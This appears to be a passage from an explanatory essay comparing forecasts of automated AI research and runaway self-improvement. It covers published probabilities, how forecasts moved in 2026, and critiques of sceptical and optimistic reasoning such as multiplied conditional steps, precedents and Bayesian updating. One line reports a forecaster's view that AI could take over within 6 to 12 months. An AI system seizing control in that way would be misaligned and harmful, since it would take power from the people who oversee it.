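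| METR pilot, experts, August 2025 | Effective compute growing three times as fast for two years | Before 2029 | 20% | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| METR pilot, superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | Before 2029 | 8% | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| Forethought | Software loop strong enough to sustain acceleration | None; assumes automated AI research | About 50% | Self-sustaining acceleration |
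| AI authors, 2023 | Feedback makes technology advance far faster | Under 5 years; assumes AI does nearly all research | Majority: about even or higher | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | End of 2027 | 35–65% | Runaway without people |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | A date only | Runaway without people |
| Astral Codex Ten | A century of technology in a year | 2 years after human-level AI | 25% | Runaway without people |

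Some of the matches are loose, because TED-AI and "superhuman AI" are levels of ability that companies could in principle reach by using far more chips while people still did part of the research.

The table omits one widely quoted number because it isn't a probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on LEAP, a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters. In 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be hard to classify, and that a quarter of the panel would call it rapid,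 would have answered 25% even if that was not their probability of rapid progress.

### Low estimates, and sceptics without numbers

Explicit estimates below 5% are hard to find for a language model modifying itself into superintelligence, the event sceptics most often have in mind. The lowest published estimates are for other events. In the METR pilot, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. Someone could expect AI capability to run away and still doubt that energy production would grow that quickly.

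The best-known sceptics give reasons but no probability. Naam estimates how much stronger the feedback loop would have to be, but not the chance that it becomes that strong. Lambert, Byrnes and the LessWrong author who doubted hard RSI don't give a probability either.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, responds to the 35–65% probability for TED-AI with "I don't think this is likely". He could mean 40%, which is within that range, or 5%, which is far below it.

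### How much disagreement survives a common event

The METR pilot is the best evidence on this, because the same people answered the question with and without a shared assumption. At first the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups then assumed that AI systems had done better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Most of the original disagreement seems to have been about whether AI would become that good at research.

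The groups didn't converge under every assumption. The forecasting specialists thought a tripling was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The sample was very small, and participants' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

Published probabilities for automated research by the end of 2027 range from 30% to something over 50%. This range is narrower than the tone of the debate suggests, but the disagreement is slightly wider than the range shows, because Clark gave the lowest probability to an event that is easier to satisfy than SAR. A model could train a successor alone while remaining a worse researcher than the best people. Clark's number may be lower partly because he wrote six months before the others.

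Researchers disagree more about what happens after automation. If Clark's 60% for 2028 is right, and Forethought is right that the loop then has an even chance of sustaining itself, the probability of automation followed by self-sustaining acceleration is about 30%. Even then, the acceleration might come after 2028 or stop well short of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers the step to superintelligence short. Any TED-AI is also a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so if a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance and TED-AI a 50% chance by the same date, the chance of TED-AI by that date, given that SAR has arrived by then, is about 71%.

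Tadepalli disputes this step. He points out that people who expect superintelligence late usually think progress beyond AI research will have to wait for other things, such as data from other fields. METR's assessment of Anthropic has no bearing on that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also treats the two events separately. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow, which he thinks "could still go either way".

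People who agree about pace can still disagree about the consequences. In the METR pilot, the experts gave each of the four extreme events a median probability of over 18%, while the superforecasters gave each 0.5% or less. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back the effects.

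### How forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its published forecasts the most. In spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that point Kokotajlo, the member who expected SAR soonest, gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027.

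The biggest reason for Lifland and colleagues was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI's own contribution is a 1.7-times speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and an observer should allow for both possibilities. Suppose someone starts with a 4% probability that the speed-up is real, and thinks METR's findings would be ten times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of about 29%. That person would need stronger evidence, or a reason to distrust the August model, to become confident. The group suspects its model was wrong and offers several preliminary explanations.

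The group also extended several trends to see when each would reach SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
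| Self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent evidence. Most of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, and two are based at least partly on staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Other forecasters changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Since many of these people were reacting to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Mowshowitz thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

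Tadepalli moved the other way, from largely endorsing METR's findings to being less comfortable with them. One reason was how OpenAI's researchers answered when the company asked what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates from this that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast. But the question compared frontier AI with an older model rather than with no AI, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

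### How accurate earlier forecasts were

None of the deadlines in the first table has passed. The record so far comes from forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and the economy, which Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed in October. Some of the clearest misses were:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
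| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

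The mathematics forecast was the median response in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Todd had given the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment yet. This fits the METR pilot, where superforecasters were most sceptical about effects on the wider world. Their record is a reason to raise their estimates of AI capability, but a much weaker reason to raise their estimates of its effect on energy use.

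In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. According to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, the 65% average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the estimated gain in researchers' productivity was then only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either that effect grew extremely fast within the year, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

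## How a very low probability is justified, and how it can be wrong

Few sceptics put a number on the probability. To argue that it is low, they usually multiply the probabilities of the steps a scenario needs, compare AI with other self-improving systems, point out that nobody knows a mechanism that would work, or define the event narrowly.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a runaway without people needs five things to happen:

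1. Models become able to do all the research that improves models.
2. Companies let them do it without people.
3. The returns to research are high enough to sustain acceleration.
4. No shortage of chips or experiments stops it.
5. It lasts until AI is far past human ability.

A sceptic who gives each step 50% gets 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That is correct only if each 50% is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

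P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If models do all the research, including choosing the experiments, AI will have turned out better than the sceptic expected, which makes some of the later steps more likely. If the conditional probabilities are 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, their product is 23%.

The difference can be even larger when one hidden fact affects every step. Suppose improving AI is equally likely to be easy, so that each step has a 90% chance, or hard, so that each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five happen is about 30%, not the 3% that comes from multiplying 50% five times. Once the first four have happened, the fifth has about a 90% chance. Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower a later step's probability, for example if fast automation uses up the easy ideas and makes it harder for the acceleration to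 last.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts a well-known mistake of this kind. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump would have to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. The mistake was to leave the later stages at 50% even if Trump won the earlier ones, though the original 2% may have been defensible.

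Arbital lists other ways for the product to come out too low. Some steps may be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a contested convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. Similarly, a model doesn't have to understand its own weights if it can improve its successor's training code. People also tend to give middling probabilities to any step they are asked about, so listing more steps lowers the product. If a 50% step is split into two equal parts, each should get about 71%, but someone who answers "about 50%" to both halves the total.

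A much longer calculation appears in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They define transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and multiply ten conditional probabilities:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
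| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or severe depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten factors almost guarantees a low result, and they avoid the simplest error by asking for conditional probabilities. But success in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, all five will be above average only 3% of the time, but their sum will be above its own average about half the time. If the outcome depends on something like the sum, requiring every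 part to succeed separately greatly underestimates its probability.

Their 0.4% estimate also doesn't apply to recursive self-improvement, which doesn't need cheap robots. AI could automate research well before it could do nearly every job, and automated research would make several of the other steps more likely.

Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply stages like this goes too far, because the product rule is correct and a few famous misses don't show that forecasters who use it are usually wrong. Not counting the steps leads to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. A detailed story about how AI takes over its own development can seem more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, have only a 35% chance of all happening. The bootstrapping argument has four premises, and if each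 has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. A useful check is to also estimate the probability of the whole event directly, and to look for the reason if the two numbers are far apart.

### Chollet and the systems that already improve themselves

A forecaster can also skip the steps and ask how often similar things have happened. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, did this in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that self-improving systems are everywhere. Better robots build better robots, empires use their armies to conquer the resources for larger ones, and investors reinvest their profits. Science is the closest comparison, because its discoveries provide tools for further discoveries. He says none of these explodes, because improving one part of a system makes another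 part the bottleneck. He calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, but expects roughly linear progress or an S-shaped curve.

*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) worked out an earlier version of the argument in a simple model. It simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and difficulty. Researchers entered the field one after another, and each picked the most valuable set of remaining discoveries achievable with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

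Chollet then imagined an AI that works faster with each discovery, while each discovery is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge has a ceiling, and so does its speed. If each discovery is worth half as much as the one before, the eleventh is worth about a thousandth of the first, and progress has nearly stopped.

Assuming a constant factor guarantees this result, and Chollet's own simulation doesn't support that assumption well. If value had kept falling as steeply as it did between the first two researchers, the third would have found about 120 points of value, not 246. Chollet says he had no data for the model and presents it as a blogger's idea that someone else would have to test. He also points out that an AI with many big discoveries ahead of it could progress exponentially for a while.

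Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially, and every input this growth needed has either kept up or been replaced. This example refutes the claim as Chollet worded it, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion, and part of the growth came from a rising human population.

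Yudkowsky's better objection is that the category is too broad. A nuclear weapon and a savings account both have positive feedback, but we can learn little about how the weapon will behave by studying the savings account. He also asks why Chollet's argument doesn't rule out what humans have achieved. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and no chimpanzee has built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. If the argument would have been wrong about humans, we need a further reason to think it is right about AI.

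Yudkowsky's example of fast improvement is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human play at Go after three days of playing against itself. It shows that a program can quickly overtake knowledge that people built up over centuries. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the example is much weaker evidence that a program could improve as quickly at research, where a good result may take months to recognise.

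The essay also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random search when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called citing it "not a promising sign". Nearly all of those problems have no pattern, unlike the problems people care about.

### Compilers, chip engineers and the strength of feedback

Another common precedent is the optimising compiler. Yampolskiy (2015) describes what might happen when someone runs one on its own source code. The first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% faster, the second adds 3%, and after a few more passes the gains stop. The faster compiler applies the same optimisations as before, only more quickly, so it finds nothing new to improve in its own code.

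Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares this to buying one bond and spending the interest, which raises income once and then leaves it flat. To test whether feedback is stronger than that, he suggests improving the product from outside and seeing how much faster the next improvement comes. He estimates that if Intel's engineers had been given computers from ten years in the future, chips would have doubled in power every 17 months instead of every 18, because computing power wasn't what limited the engineers. If the engineers had themselves been simulated minds running on Intel's chips, chips 64 times as fast would have made progress 64 times as fast.

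He calls the second case unrealistic and uses it only to show what strong feedback looks like. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce each other without making growth accelerate. He added that it's an open question which AIs would have the stronger kind of feedback. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs wouldn't take off.

The research agent in the "ignition test" was no better at improving agents than the one people had designed, which is how a compiler behaves. Newer Claude models, however, sped up the same training code 52-fold, compared with threefold for an older one. The compiler is therefore a good precedent for an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold around a fixed model, but not for research that produces new models.

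### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more careful argument from precedent. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, through a long period of accelerating growth. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, and concludes that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

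Some of his reasons are about bottlenecks and physical limits. Others come from the history of research:

- American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became 18 times less productive, and companies kept chips improving only by spending vastly more on it.
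- In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this pattern. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first no matter who is fishing.

In a blog post, CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, works out what would follow if designing machines had the same diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, over a long time T it grows roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linearly. CITP presents this as plausible but unproven. The result also depends on how one measures intelligence.

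David Chalmers defended the opposite view in 2010 with his proportionality thesis. He argued that a 10% increase in the intelligence of one generation would probably lead to an increase of more than 10% in the next, because small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

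Thorstad answers that Chalmers's example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still couldn't have done what Turing did. Both replies are convincing. The example makes it plausible that the thesis held at one point, but gives no reason to think it would hold through many rounds of improvement.

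Thorstad's evidence shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that a growing AI workforce would fail to make up for it. Chip research became 18 times harder, yet chips improved exponentially for over 40 years because research inputs grew fast enough. His bottleneck argument also allows for large effects. In his example, a tenth of a process can't be sped up, but the whole process can still become almost ten times as fast. His case is strong against growth over many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against an acceleration that stops after one or two.

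There is also a limit to how low a number precedents can support. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet explains Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a success on the next trial as

(successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

If someone lists ten self-improving systems and none of them exploded, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of exploding, or about 8%. Getting down to 1% would take 98 such systems, all similar enough to AI to count. The rule assumes that every underlying frequency is equally likely before any systems are counted, and a sceptic may reasonably start from a lower probability. But then the low result comes mostly from that starting probability, not from the list.

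### When nobody knows a mechanism

Another sceptical argument is that nobody can describe how a language model would make itself superintelligent. The strength of this argument depends on how likely people would have been to find a mechanism by now if one existed. If that chance is d, failing to find a mechanism multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − d. A starting probability of 50% falls to 17% if d is 80%, but only to 47% if d is 10%.

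For hard RSI, in which a network converts itself into a better design without losing what it knows, d is moderate. Interpretability researchers have spent years trying to understand networks well enough to change them deliberately. They would probably have noticed an easy method, but they wouldn't have noticed one that only a much more capable model could find or use. Their failure to find a method is therefore good evidence that hard RSI isn't close, but weaker evidence that it's impossible.

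The objection mostly doesn't apply to easy RSI, because its mechanism is ordinary AI research, which companies already use models to do. The strength of the feedback is still uncertain.

People who argue this way often reject the possible routes one at a time. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance each to direct edits of the weights, training on the model's own outputs, rewriting the scaffold, and doing the research for a successor. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one works is

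1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

Giving each of the four routes a 5% chance of working doesn't justify a 5% estimate that at least one will work. But the routes aren't independent, because some problems, such as a lack of good verifiers, would hurt all four. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 5%, and it can't be more than 20% however they are related. People who think recursive self-improvement is likely can misuse the same sum by listing dozens of vaguely described routes and giving each a few per cent. Both sides can also overlook combinations of routes. For example, a scaffold that collects useful notes and a training method that puts them into the weights might together achieve what neither does alone.

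Even an objection that seems strong may contain a mistake, which limits how low a probability it can justify. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that an argument is right. If it is, the probability of runaway improvement is 0.1%, and if not, the sceptic would put it at 20%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, almost all of which comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even an argument that looks like a proof may be wrong. Zenil, for example, claimed that collapse was inevitable, then withdrew the claim in a revision of the same paper.

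### Narrowing the event

The easiest way to get a very low probability is to ask about a very specific event. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI research will at some point sustain its own acceleration. If it does, they see a 25% chance that people play no part. If that also happens, they see a 10% chance that the decisive growth takes only days, and given all of this, a 50% chance that a single model does it all. Multiplying these gives the full scenario a 0.5% chance. The same person can call that scenario very unlikely and still think self-sustaining acceleration is a serious possibility.

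It is reasonable to narrow the event if the narrow event is the one that matters. Someone planning an emergency response, for example, may care a great deal whether there would be days or years to act. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it happens within minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years, and argues that one or the other is highly likely. An argument that training runs take months is strong evidence against a fast takeoff, but it leaves a moderate one possible. Likewise, Toby Ord argues in his Forethought paper that growth to infinity is very hard to achieve, but his argument still allows growth faster than any exponential.

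A demanding definition can also lower the probability without anyone noticing. Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* requires recursive self-improvement to be a loop that loses no efficiency. Hardly any engineering process meets that condition, so recursive self-improvement in this sense is unlikely almost by definition. But a loop can lose some efficiency and still accelerate, as in Jones's growth equation with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6.

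A broad definition makes a high probability just as easy to justify. If recursive self-improvement means that one model helps to train the next, its probability is close to 100%, because it has already happened. An estimate based on one definition is no use to someone asking about a different one.

### How evidence should move an estimate

Once two people agree on an event, they can ask how much each new observation should change their minds. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

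new odds = old odds × P(observation | event will happen) / P(observation | it won't)

The last part is the likelihood ratio. A 1% probability means odds of 1 to 99. If an observation is five times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 5 to 99, which is about 5%. A sceptic can therefore take a striking result fully into account and still think the event unlikely:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
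|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 36% |
| 20 | 17% | 69% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |

People who start with different probabilities should gradually come together if they agree on the ratios, but they often disagree about them. For example, two people who both start at 1% for a runaway might interpret METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of improvement has roughly doubled differently. One thinks a doubling is five times as likely if a runaway is coming. The other uses a ratio of 1.2, because they think companies will have spurts like this either way, such as when they adopt a new training method. After the same report, the first is at 4.8% and the second at 1.2%. If they treat two more findings the same way, they end up at 56% and 1.7%.

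Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they disagree only about the ratio. The first has also assumed that the three findings are independent. If all three come from the same few Claude models, the second and third add little evidence, and 56% is far too high.

Chollet and Yudkowsky had this kind of dispute over exceptional people. Chollet argued that if intelligence gave great power, people with very high IQs would have far more control over the world than they do. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't see the strong Bayesian evidence here". He argued that human brains are all nearly the same size and run at the same speed, so even if a mind a million times faster could do extraordinary things, the mathematician John von Neumann would have achieved about as much as he did. If the limited power of high-IQ people is 95% as likely in a world where intelligence gives great power as in one where it gives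 little, observing it should lower a person's belief that intelligence gives great power from 50% to only 49%. Yudkowsky is right that the evidence is weak, because it covers such a small range of minds.

The same test applies to his own prediction in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process turned on itself would either flatline or take off. For several years, models have helped to build somewhat better models, which looks more like the middle course he thought extremely unlikely. He can reply that people still direct the work, so nobody has yet fully turned the process on itself. That is a fair defence, but it also means those years aren't much evidence for his view.

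The best way to limit such disputes is for both sides to state their probabilities before they see the result. For example, if a test compared how well an old and a new Claude could build a successor, a believer and a sceptic could each write down two probabilities: the chance of a clear win for the new one if runaway self-improvement were coming, and the chance if it weren't. They might still choose different ratios between the two, but neither could adjust them afterwards to fit the outcome.

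### High estimates from short trends

Many high estimates rely on a recent trend continuing, but it may not. Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model in which the human population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Data on AI's acceleration cover a much shorter period. If the pace of progress has doubled once in about a year, a forecaster can't tell from that alone whether it will stay at twice the old rate or double again every year. Over the next five years, staying at twice the old rate would give ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. Doubling every year would give 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 years' worth in successive years, or 124 in total.

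A short burst of fast progress is also weak evidence because people who expect a plateau also predict such a burst. Even in Chollet's model, where the AI eventually stagnates, progress can look exponential at first. The likelihood ratio for a year of fast growth may therefore be close to one, unless something besides the shape of the curve points to AI as the cause.

High estimates can also depend on unstated steps. Going from a rising benchmark index to superintelligence within a few years requires the trend to last, the index to measure the skills that research needs, computing power to keep up, and progress to carry over to work without clear answers. If each condition has an 85% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all four is about 52%. That is still high, but well below what someone might estimate from the rising index alone.

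Long trends can mislead sceptics in the same way. In August 2012, when deep learning was beginning to transform AI, Chollet wrote that the field had made slow, roughly linear progress since the 1950s.
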